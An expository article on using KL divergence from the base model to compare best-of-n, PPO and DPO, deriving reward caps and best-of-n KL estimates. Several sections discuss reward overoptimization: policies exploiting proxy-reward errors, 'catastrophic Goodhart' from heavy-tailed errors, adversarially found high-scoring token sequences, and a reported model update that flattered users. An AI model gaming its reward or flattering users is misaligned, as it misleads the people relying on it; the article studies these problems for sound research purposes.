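# KL divergence as a common measure of optimization strength: comparing best-of-n, reinforcement learning and direct preference methods

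## Proxy rewards, three ways to optimize them, and KL from the base model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and drawing from those probabilities. After training a model on a large body of text, developers usually try to make its responses score higher on some measure of quality. They can draw several responses and keep the best one, train the model by reinforcement learning, or train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. Comparing these methods requires a common measure of how far each one moves the model from where it started. Since 2019, many researchers have used the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They compare methods at equal KL, on the assumption that methods that move a model equally far have optimized equally hard. Whether this comparison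 is fair depends on what KL measures and how each method changes the model's responses.

In this literature, a *policy* is a language model treated as a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt. For a prompt x and response y, π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y, which is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The *base model* is the policy before optimization, and researchers measure KL from it. Developers have usually trained it further after pretraining, often by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written examples. Papers also call it the reference, initial or SFT policy.

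### Rewards learned from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, so developers learn one from people's choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had labelers read a Reddit post with two summaries and pick the better one. On about 64,000 such choices they trained a *reward model*, which is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y). Training adjusts the reward model until the difference between two scores predicts the labelers' choice:

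P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

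The resulting reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the labelers. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version about 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored it higher in fewer than 67% of cases. The model was biased toward longer summaries, and a method that optimizes its scores can exploit that bias.

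The imperfect score that a method actually optimizes is the *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* is the score that stands for what developers really want, and researchers use it only to evaluate. Ideally it would come from people, but people are slow and expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the labelers. It judged 100,000 pairs of responses, smaller reward models learned from those judgments, and the optimization used only the smaller ones. Every response then had a proxy score and a gold score, both cheap to compute. (The gold score in such a setup is gold by convention; the large reward model has flaws of its own.)

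*Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers liked summaries better after light optimization, then less and less as it continued, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to the labelers' preferences. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting because the policy does get better at the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. He gives the example of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped in April 2025 and withdrew three days later. A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down had outweighed the other rewards, and the model validated nearly anything users told it. Before release, benchmarks had looked good and users in trials had preferred the new version.

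### Three ways to optimize a proxy reward

In a toy case that illustrates each method, a model answers a question with A or B, each with probability 1/2, and the proxy reward is 1 for A and 0 for B.

*Best-of-n* does not change the model's weights. For each prompt, the developer draws n responses from the base model, scores them with the proxy reward and keeps the highest-scoring one. The distribution of the kept responses is the optimized policy. A larger n optimizes more strongly. In the toy case, best-of-n returns B only if every draw is B, so the probability of A rises to 3/4 at n = 2, to 7/8 at n = 3 and to 15/16 at n = 4. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching the scale of the proxy reward has no effect. Computation grows with n because each kept response requires n draws. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000.

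Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The standard algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A gradient step then makes the tokens of responses that scored above expectation more likely, and the tokens of those that scored below expectation less likely. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from the one that wrote the batch. The updated policy writes the next batch, so the changes build on one another and can in time reach responses that the base model would almost never have produced. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward:

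R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]

The fraction inside the logarithm is the *density ratio*, a response's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the base model. The penalty lowers the reward for responses that the policy writes much more often than the base model does. Stiennon and colleagues used it to keep the policy exploring, so that it does not collapse onto a single kind of response, and to keep the policy's outputs similar to the reward model's training data.

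The policy that maximizes the penalized reward, called the *tilted policy*, gives each response its base probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the toy case, A has a probability of 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.9 when β = 0.46, and its probability approaches 1 as β shrinks toward zero. PPO searches for this policy in small steps and may stop well short of it, so the two main ways to optimize harder are to lower β and to train for more steps. Developers have often set β very low. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of most of their runs, so only the length of training and PPO's own limits restrained the policy.

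Direct preference methods skip the reward model. The best known is DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who ran the formula for the tilted policy backwards. If a policy is the tilted policy for some reward, then that reward equals β log [π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels, and the log density ratio can take the reward model's place in the training loss. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

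−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_base(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_base(y_l|x)] )

During this training, the policy learns from a fixed set of response pairs and generates no responses itself. Each gradient step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly.

Here β sets how large the gap between the two log density ratios must be to match a given preference. Suppose labelers choose A over B 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward lead of 1. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 1/β. With β = 0.46, the gap is about 2.2 and the policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same as under the penalized reward. With β = 0.1, the gap is 10 and the odds in favor of A are about 22,000 to 1. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimization, as do more passes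 over the data, up to a point.

If only two responses were possible, the gap between their log-probabilities would determine the whole distribution, but real text allows many others. The gap can widen while both responses become less likely, and the lost probability then goes to text that appears in no pair. So although β comes from a KL penalty, the DPO loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from the base model on the responses it now generates.

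### KL and forward KL

The KL of an optimized policy from the base model is the average log density ratio over the responses that the optimized policy itself writes:

KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]

Researchers then average over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so KL also adds up over tokens. A hundred tokens that contribute 0.1 nats each give a total of 10 nats. When the KL is 10 nats, the policy's responses are typically about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the base model.

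When the toy model moves from 1/2 and 1/2 to 0.9 and 0.1,

KL = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

*Forward KL* is the same quantity with the roles reversed, averaged over the base model's responses:

forward KL = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

The gap between the two numbers comes from B. The optimized policy writes B one time in ten, so B has little weight in KL, but the base model writes it half the time, so B dominates forward KL. If the optimized policy never wrote B, KL would rise only to log 2, or 0.693 nats, while forward KL would become infinite. KL rises sharply when a policy starts giving responses that the base model almost never gave, but only modestly when it stops giving responses that the base model often gave. Because the two directions give different values, KL is not a true distance, though people in the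 field call it one, as Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook. Lambert and many others call the first quantity "reverse KL".

### How KL became the horizontal axis

KL was first used in this line of work as a penalty to restrain training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adopted the penalty from earlier research on dialogue systems. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them "hard to compare". To hold KL fixed across comparisons, they added a controller that raised β when KL was above a target and lowered it when KL was below. The target was 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerful text.

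The same paper has an early plot of reward against KL. For a task with a known reward function, a sentiment classifier, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each KL and plotted it alongside their PPO runs. After two million samples the runs fell clearly short of that line, and longer training closed most of the gap. Policies at the same KL therefore earned different rewards, even with one algorithm and one reward function.

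Stiennon and colleagues then plotted labelers' preferences against KL and captioned the plot as showing the "degree of reward model optimization". In an appendix, they compared best-of-n with PPO using KL "as a distance metric", with best-of-n's KL given by the formula log n − (n−1)/n. At the same average reward, labelers found the two methods' summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy was farther from the base model.

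In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that proxy reward rose roughly linearly with √KL during training. They used a β of only 0.001, so the penalty can hardly have produced the pattern. Their explanation is that for small changes to a policy, reward grows in proportion to the change and KL in proportion to its square. In the toy model, raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a KL of 0.020 nats, and raising it twice as far, to 0.7, gives 0.082, about four times as much. Bai and colleagues hoped to use the linear relationship to predict how far a policy must move to reach a given reward, and speculated more boldly that it might be an upper limit on reward at each KL.

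Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against √KL for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning and fitted curves to the results. They warned against using KL to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization.

Despite the warning, people still read KL as an amount of optimization. Lambert's 2026 *Lecture 10* describes "KL distance" as the optimization distance spent. The KL penalty remains in most training from human feedback, but many developers of reasoning models and tool-using agents have dropped it. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models, and TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The TMax team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and set β to zero. Developers who train without the penalty may still log KL, partly because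 a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

### Cost and effort

KL has two uses here, and papers can easily switch from one to the other. In the penalty, it measures how far the model has moved from a base model whose fluency, variety and general competence developers want to keep. On the horizontal axis, it measures how hard a method has optimized the proxy. Gao and colleagues' description of KL as "a resource to be spent" fits both uses. Asking whether equal KL makes for a fair comparison can therefore mean asking whether two policies at the same KL have lost equally much of the base model's good qualities, or whether they have optimized the proxy equally hard.

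Two policies can have the same KL from the base model but different average proxy rewards. Suppose the toy model opens each answer with "Sure" or "Certainly" with equal probability, regardless of whether A or B follows, and the proxy reward ignores the opening. One policy raises the probability of A to 0.9 and leaves the openings unchanged. Another raises the probability of "Certainly" to 0.9 and leaves A and B at 0.5. Both have a KL of 0.368 nats, but the first raises the average proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.9, while the second leaves it at 0.5. A third policy that makes both changes has the same average reward as the first but twice the KL, 0.736 nats.

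## What a given KL guarantees about reward

For a given base model and reward, a policy's KL from the base model caps its gain in average reward, and the cap is the same for best-of-n, PPO and DPO. This shared cap is the best argument for a common KL scale. The KL is defined however a developer produced the policy, as long as the base model could have written every response the optimized policy writes. Still, KL does not determine how much reward a policy earns, as the example of the policy that favors "Certainly" shows.

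### Deriving the cap

The cap follows from the fact that KL is never negative. Take any function f that assigns a number to each response. Multiply each response's base probability by exp(f) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, which gives a new policy π_f. Writing out the KL of an optimized policy π from π_f gives

KL(π ‖ π_f) = KL(π ‖ π_base) − E_π[f] + log E_base[exp(f)]

where E_π and E_base are averages over the responses of the optimized policy and the base model. The left side is at least zero, so

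E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_base) + log E_base[exp(f)].

This is the entropy inequality. To turn it into a limit on reward, set f = t(r − μ), where μ is the base model's average reward on the prompt and t is any positive number. The left side becomes t times the policy's gain over the base model. The last term depends on how often the base model produces unusually high rewards. Rewards have *sub-Gaussian tails with scale σ* if log E_base[exp(t(r − μ))] is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. A Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality, so the condition says, roughly, that extreme rewards are no more common than under that bell curve. Writing K for the policy's KL and dividing by t,

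gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, so we can pick the t that makes the right side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(2K)/2, and

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

No policy can gain more than 2σ at K = 2, or more than 4σ at K = 8. Doubling the possible gain takes four times the KL. If rewards are Gaussian, about one base-model response in 44 scores at least 2σ above average, and about one in 32,000 scores at least 4σ above.

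*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024; later published by Mroueh and Nitsure under the same title) proved this cap for language model policies. For sub-Gaussian rewards, the proof confirmed the earlier guess by Bai and colleagues that a linear function of √KL might be an upper limit. Mroueh stressed that a better algorithm cannot break this limit. The only way to raise it at a given KL is to start from a base model whose rewards have a wider spread.

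The relevant spread is among responses to the same prompt, because a policy cannot choose its prompts. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the proof with KL averaged over prompts and adds a second limit that depends on the amount of preference data. The average doesn't show how a policy's KL is distributed across prompts, which affects how much reward it can gain. Suppose σ is 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, where all responses score the same. A policy with a KL of 2 nats on every prompt can gain at most 1 on average. A policy with 4 nats on the useful prompts and none on the others has the same average KL but can gain up to 1.41.

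If a reward lies in a fixed range, σ is at most half the width of that range. In the toy case with rewards of 0 and 1, σ is 0.5, so the cap at 0.368 nats is 0.43. Raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the average reward by 0.4, close to the cap. Reward models usually have no fixed range, though, because their last layer can output any number.

σ can be much larger than the reward's standard deviation, so using the standard deviation in its place can give a cap that is too low. Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The standard deviation is 0.1. A policy that succeeds half the time, and otherwise leaves the base model's responses in their original proportions, has a KL of 1.61 nats and gains 0.49. Using the standard deviation as σ would cap the gain at 0.18, well below what this policy achieves. The correct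 cap, with σ = 0.5, is 0.90.

### The policy that reaches the cap

Setting f = r/β in the identity above turns π_f into the tilted policy. Multiplying through by β and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_base) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_tilted), where Z = E_base[exp(r/β)].

The left side is the average penalized reward from the previous section. On the right, β log Z is the same for every policy, and the other term subtracts β for each nat of KL between the policy and the tilted policy. The average penalized reward is therefore at most β log Z, and only the tilted policy reaches it. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) derives the tilted distribution this way for generative models, and *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states the same identity for language model alignment.

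In the toy case with β = 0.455, the tilted policy answers A 90% of the time and has a penalized reward of 0.73. A policy that always answers A has a higher average reward of 1, but its KL is 0.693, so its penalized reward is only 0.68.

The tilted policy also has the highest average reward of any policy with the same KL or less. If one of these policies had a higher average reward, its penalized reward would also be higher, which the identity rules out. Varying β therefore traces the best possible reward-KL curve.

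For Gaussian rewards we can work out the whole curve. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(r/β) moves its center up by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged. The KL between two bell curves of width σ whose centers are a distance m apart is m²/(2σ²), so here

gain = σ²/β and K = σ²/(2β²), which together give gain = σ√(2K).

The tilted policy reaches the cap at every KL. With σ = 1, it gains 2 in reward at 2 nats (β = 0.5) and 4 at 8 nats (β = 0.25). Trained policies often fall well below the cap.

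The Gaussian calculation used the KL between two distributions of rewards, although the policy's KL is between two distributions of responses. In general,

KL of responses = KL of rewards + average KL among responses with equal reward.

Tilting changes the probability of all equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so for the tilted policy the last term is zero.

### What a high KL leaves open

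For other policies the last term can be arbitrarily large, because changes of tone, opening or layout add to it even when the reward function ignores them. Gao and colleagues gave such changes, which raise neither the proxy nor the gold reward, as another reason not to use KL to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms.

They also pointed out that a very small but well-aimed change can greatly alter behavior. Suppose a base model refuses harmful requests 10% of the time. A policy that always refuses, using the same refusals in the same proportions, has a KL of log 10, or 2.3 nats, which is about 0.01 nats per token for a 200-token response. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues suspected that simply declining to answer was probably enough for a very good score on prompts designed to elicit harm. On such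 prompts, a policy could earn most of the available reward within 2 or 3 nats.

KL therefore limits how much reward a policy can have gained, but doesn't guarantee any gain. If rewards are sub-Gaussian, a policy at 0.02 nats cannot have gained more than 0.2σ. A policy at 50 nats could have gained up to 10σ, but it could also have gained nothing or lost reward.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

Even the one-sided guarantee depends on the tails of the reward distribution. For somewhat fatter tails that still fall off exponentially, Mroueh adds a term to the cap, making it σ√(2K) + cK, where c is larger for tails that fall more slowly. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the added term raises the cap at K = 8 nats from 4 to 8. If the tail falls more slowly than every exponential, the distribution is *heavy-tailed* and there is no cap.

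Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward has a heavy tail under the base model, then for any target reward and any positive KL, however small, some policy beats the target at a lower KL. They constructed such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. This raises the average reward by roughly c or more. The KL is at most about c/t times the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the total probability of those responses under the base model. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks toward zero as t rises.

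Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. A base model with this reward distribution would score above 1,000 about once in 900 million responses. A policy that does so once in 100 responses has an average reward of about 15 and a KL of 0.15 nats. If the reward were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the average could rise by at most 0.95 at that KL. If the threshold is instead a million and the policy exceeds it once in 100,000 responses, the average reward is still about 15, but the KL falls to 0.0003 nats.

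If the proxy reward is the sum of true utility and an error, and only the error has a heavy tail, the cap still applies to utility. At 0.15 nats, utility can rise by at most 0.55σ, where σ is the standard deviation of utility, and at 0.0003 nats by at most about 0.02σ. So the proxy reward can grow without limit while utility stays at the base model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

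This result shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. In the example, PPO would first have to generate a response that the base model writes once in 900 million tries. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that reward and KL would both grow during training. The problem is also not specific to KL. When they modeled optimization as keeping only responses above a proxy-score threshold, a heavy-tailed error again left utility at the base level as the threshold rose.

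It's also unclear how often real reward models have heavy tails. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded and some σ always exists. But if a few responses have enormous scores, that σ may be too large for the cap to be useful. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly Gaussian. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly Gaussian, but the larger model's were ambiguous.

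They then searched directly for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one they found scored about 1.9 above the chat model's average, but the chat model would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by about 0.02. This is good evidence against an easy exploit in this reward model, though no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

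More recent attacks have found heavier tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a small policy to feed tokens directly into an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Even with a KL penalty, the policy's rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian. A second reward model's scores for the decoded text rose at first and then fell. However, the cap on reward at a given KL depends on how often the base model produces extreme scores, and this experiment measured the tail only after the policy had been trained to produce them.

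Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an order α above 1. It approaches KL as α approaches 1, and a higher α gives more weight to large density ratios. For α = 2, it is the logarithm of the average density ratio over the optimized policy's responses, whereas KL is the average of the logarithm. The policy that scores above 1,000 once in a hundred responses has a KL of 0.15 nats but a Rényi divergence of 11.4 nats. Raising the threshold to a million lowers the KL but raises the Rényi divergence to 18.3 nats. Zhang and colleagues proved that a given Rényi divergence does bound the gain for reward tails that fall like exp(−x^θ), including heavy ones with θ below 1.

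Best-of-n limits this problem because it makes no response more than n times as likely as before. Under the same heavy tails, its reward grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), up to a constant factor. So at equal KL, a trained policy could in principle exploit rare errors that best-of-n could not.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the Rényi penalty in training, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They raised the proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses but stretches the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it mostly rose and leveled off. But they used the same β throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL. The Rényi penalty was therefore heavier for any given policy, which may account for some of the stability.

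### Proxy gain and gold gain

The cap applies to whichever reward we put into it, using that reward's own σ. It also limits losses, since the average can't fall by more than σ√(2K). A low KL therefore limits how much fluency or accuracy a policy can lose on average, if the score for that quality has thin tails. But we can infer very little about overoptimization from the cap, because at 8 nats the average gold reward could be anywhere from 4σ below the base model's average to 4σ above it.

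Suppose that proxy and gold rewards are both Gaussian across the base model's responses, with correlation ρ. Tilting the base model toward the proxy until the KL reaches 8 nats raises the mean proxy reward by 4 standard deviations, whatever ρ is. The mean gold reward changes by 4ρ of its own standard deviations, which is a gain of 3.6 if ρ = 0.9, no change if ρ = 0, and a loss of 2 if ρ = −0.5.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the gold gain of a policy tilted toward the proxy. The gain equals the covariance between the gold reward and the density ratio across the base model's responses, so gold reward rises if the responses that became more likely tend to be the better ones. An error in the proxy enters the density ratio as exp(error/β). If the proxy overrates a response by 1 point, that response gets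 an extra factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and of 22,000 at β = 0.1. Stronger optimization, meaning a smaller β, therefore shifts weight toward the responses the proxy overrates most.

Mroueh shows how this could produce the familiar rise and fall of the gold reward. If the proxy's overestimate grows by at least δ per nat, the upper limit on gold gain becomes roughly σ√(2K) − δK. (The two terms involve different policies, one tilted toward the proxy and one toward the gold reward, but this formula treats their KLs as equal.) With δ = 0.25σ, the limit peaks at 2σ at 8 nats and returns to zero at 32 nats. The growing overestimate is an assumption, and the formula doesn't explain why reward models overestimate.

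Thin tails do not rule out overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues proved that if utility and error are independent and both have thin tails, and utility has no upper limit, then utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. But Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have thin tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent of utility, because responses with large errors may have features that make them worse. They also note that errors averaging zero at every level of utility would not be enough to guarantee that utility grows. If errors are large for responses of ordinary utility and absent for the best and worst responses, the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from responses of ordinary utility.

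### Forward KL and the exact gain

For the tilted policy there is an exact formula for the gain, as well as a cap. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that

gain = β × (KL + forward KL).

The sum in parentheses is the *Jeffreys divergence*. The result follows from the tilted policy's log density ratio, which is r/β − log Z by definition. Its average over the tilted policy's responses is KL, and its average over the base model's responses is minus the forward KL. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z and leaves the gain divided by β. The proof assumes nothing about tails except that the averages are finite.

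The balance between the two KLs depends on the distribution of rewards under the base model, as three cases from this section show:

| Base-model rewards | β | KL | Forward KL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Success rate raised from 50% to 90% | 0.455 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.4 |
| Success rate raised from 1% to 50% | 0.218 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

When rewards are Gaussian, the two KLs are equal and the formula reduces to σ√(2K). When success is rare, KL is much larger than forward KL, because the policy often writes responses that the base model seldom wrote but still writes the base model's usual ones too.

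Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their formula as an improvement on the √KL rule. The formula is exact, while the older result is an upper bound that still holds for every policy when rewards are sub-Gaussian. The formula shows that the best possible curve of reward against KL need not be a straight line in √KL, so a bend may come from the reward distribution rather than a fault in the algorithm. Two tasks can also have different best curves even if their rewards have the same standard deviation, so comparing gains at equal KL across tasks, base models or reward models is risky.

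With the base model, reward and prompts fixed, each KL along the best curve normally corresponds to one β, one forward KL and one gain, so a plot that shows only KL still identifies each tilted policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate this curve before any training by sampling responses from the base model and reweighting them. About a thousand samples per prompt are usually enough, but a small β requires more. With 10,000 samples, the KL of the reweighted sample cannot exceed log 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

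The exact formula does not hold for policies off the curve, which include most trained ones. The "Certainly" policy has the same KL and forward KL as the one that answers A 90% of the time, but it does not increase reward. Adding forward KL to a plot would show how much less likely a policy has made the base model's usual responses, but a reader would still need the reward to know what the policy had gained.

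## The KL of best-of-n sampling

To place best-of-n on a plot of reward against KL, researchers need its KL from the base model, which they rarely measure. Since Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summaries, most have instead used the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which depends only on n, the number of draws, and not on the prompt, the base model or the reward. It is an upper bound on the KL, and for some prompts the true value is far lower.

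### Deriving the formula

Suppose we rank all possible responses to a prompt from lowest reward to highest and lay them end to end on the line from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its base probability. We can then sample from the base model by picking a point uniformly at random and returning the response whose segment contains it. We can sample from best-of-n by picking n such points independently and returning the response at the rightmost one.

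The rightmost point V lies below a position v only if all n points do, which has probability vⁿ. V therefore has density nvⁿ⁻¹, while a single uniform point has density 1. The ratio of the two densities at v is nvⁿ⁻¹, and the KL is the average of its logarithm over V:

KL = E[log(nVⁿ⁻¹)] = log n + (n−1) E[log V] = log n − (n−1)/n,

because E[log V] = −1/n. The log n term is the log ratio at the far right end of the line. The subtracted term, which approaches 1 as n grows, reflects that the rightmost point usually falls a little short of that end.

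Swapping the two distributions in the same calculation gives a forward KL of n − 1 − log n, which Mroueh lists along with formulas for several other divergences.

| n | KL formula (nats) | Forward KL formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 100 | 3.61 | 94.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 59,988 |

Once n is large, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats of KL. Forward KL grows faster, almost in proportion to n, because best-of-n nearly stops returning responses that the base model often writes. At n = 100, a median-ranked response is about 10²⁸ times less likely under best-of-n than under the base model.

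Few people use best-of-n for heavy optimization because it needs too many draws, as the last row of the table shows. According to OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to reach 10 nats.

### Why the true KL is lower

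The derivation compares two distributions of points on a line, but best-of-n returns a response. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is therefore only an upper bound on the KL.

Suppose a response's segment runs from a to b. The base model writes the response with probability b − a, and best-of-n returns it with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. Within the segment, the rightmost of n points tends to lie toward the right end. The formula includes this shift in the KL from the base model, although every point in the segment gives the same response.

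Mroueh gave a second proof using the data processing inequality, the general rule that applying the same operation to two random quantities cannot increase the KL between them. Turning a point into a response is such an operation. This proof also covers rewards with ties. The formula is exact if rewards vary continuously and no two responses have the same reward, which is possible for a model with continuous outputs.

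OpenAI's post called the formula exact only for a distribution without "point masses", meaning single outcomes with positive probability. A language model's distribution over text consists entirely of point masses, but many later papers used the formula as an equality.

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the error with the toy case of two equally likely answers, A and B. With n = 10, best-of-n returns B only once in 1,024 tries, so its KL is

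(1023/1024) log(2 × 1023/1024) + (1/1024) log(2/1024) = 0.69 nats,

while the formula gives 1.40. More draws barely change the true value, which cannot exceed log 2. The formula keeps rising, to 3.61 at n = 100 and 10 at n = 60,000.

### When the formula is accurate

The error comes from the width of the segments, so it is small when every response is improbable. Beirami and colleagues proved that if no two responses have the same reward, the formula overstates the KL by at most

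2n(n−1) × Σ_y π_base(y|x)².

The sum is the probability that two draws from the base model are identical, which is at most the probability δ of the most likely response. The formula is therefore accurate when n²δ is well below 1. The bound equals four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n draws, so developers can estimate it by counting these pairs.

Long open-ended answers easily pass this test. A 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. If no response is more likely than that, the formula is correct to many decimal places even at n = 60,000.

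The formula log n − (n − 1)/n often overstates the KL of best-of-n for short factual answers. Suppose the highest-reward answer to "What is the capital of France?" has a base probability of 0.5. At n = 100, best-of-n almost always returns that answer, so its KL is about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.61. In general, if the highest-reward response has base probability ε and nε is well above 1, the formula overstates the KL by at least about log(nε) − 1, which grows without limit as n increases.

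Many cases lie between these two conditions. For responses with equal probabilities, Beirami and colleagues found that the formula stayed close to the true KL while n was well below the number of possible responses, and that the true KL leveled off once n reached that number. They also constructed a case with five responses, in which the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, best-of-n usually misses the best response and returns the second-best, so the KL is only 1.4 nats. The KL stays near that value until n approaches 10,000, then climbs to 9.2 nats as best-of-n returns the best response more often, whereas the formula rises smoothly throughout. The formula can therefore be badly wrong even when the top response is very rare, if another response near the top is common.

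### Estimating the KL from the response that best-of-n keeps

Beirami and colleagues' replacement estimator uses the base model's probability for the kept response, ε. Let q = 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ, the chance that at least one of n draws gives that response. The estimate is

q log(q/ε) + (1−q) [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n].

This estimate assumes that the kept response has the highest reward of all. The first term is then that response's exact contribution to the KL, and the second applies the continuous calculation to the rest of the line. The estimate is close to the old formula when nε is tiny and close to log(1/ε) when nε is large. In the toy case at n = 10, the estimate is 0.687 nats and the true value is 0.685.

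To compute the estimate, a developer needs n and the log probability of the kept response under the base model, at the same sampling settings used to draw the responses. The estimate varies between runs, so the developer averages it over runs and prompts. It varies most when best-of-n keeps a very rare response in some runs and a common one in others.

The estimate always lies between zero and the old formula. Beirami and colleagues also conjecture that its average is never below the true KL. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. They did prove that the average of a simpler quantity, log(q/ε), is never below the true KL, though it is too high by nearly 1 nat when responses are improbable and n is large. Anyone who needs a guaranteed upper bound can use the lower of the old formula and a well-estimated average of log(q/ε).

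Beirami and colleagues tested the estimator on only four real prompts, taken from the Alpaca dataset, with answers sampled from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. Since the exact KL is hard to compute for a real model, they compared the estimator with a tighter upper bound based on the probability of the top response, which they estimated from 100 samples. On the two prompts with the most predictable answers, including the one about France, the estimator was close to this bound and well below the old formula, which was already loose at n = 20.

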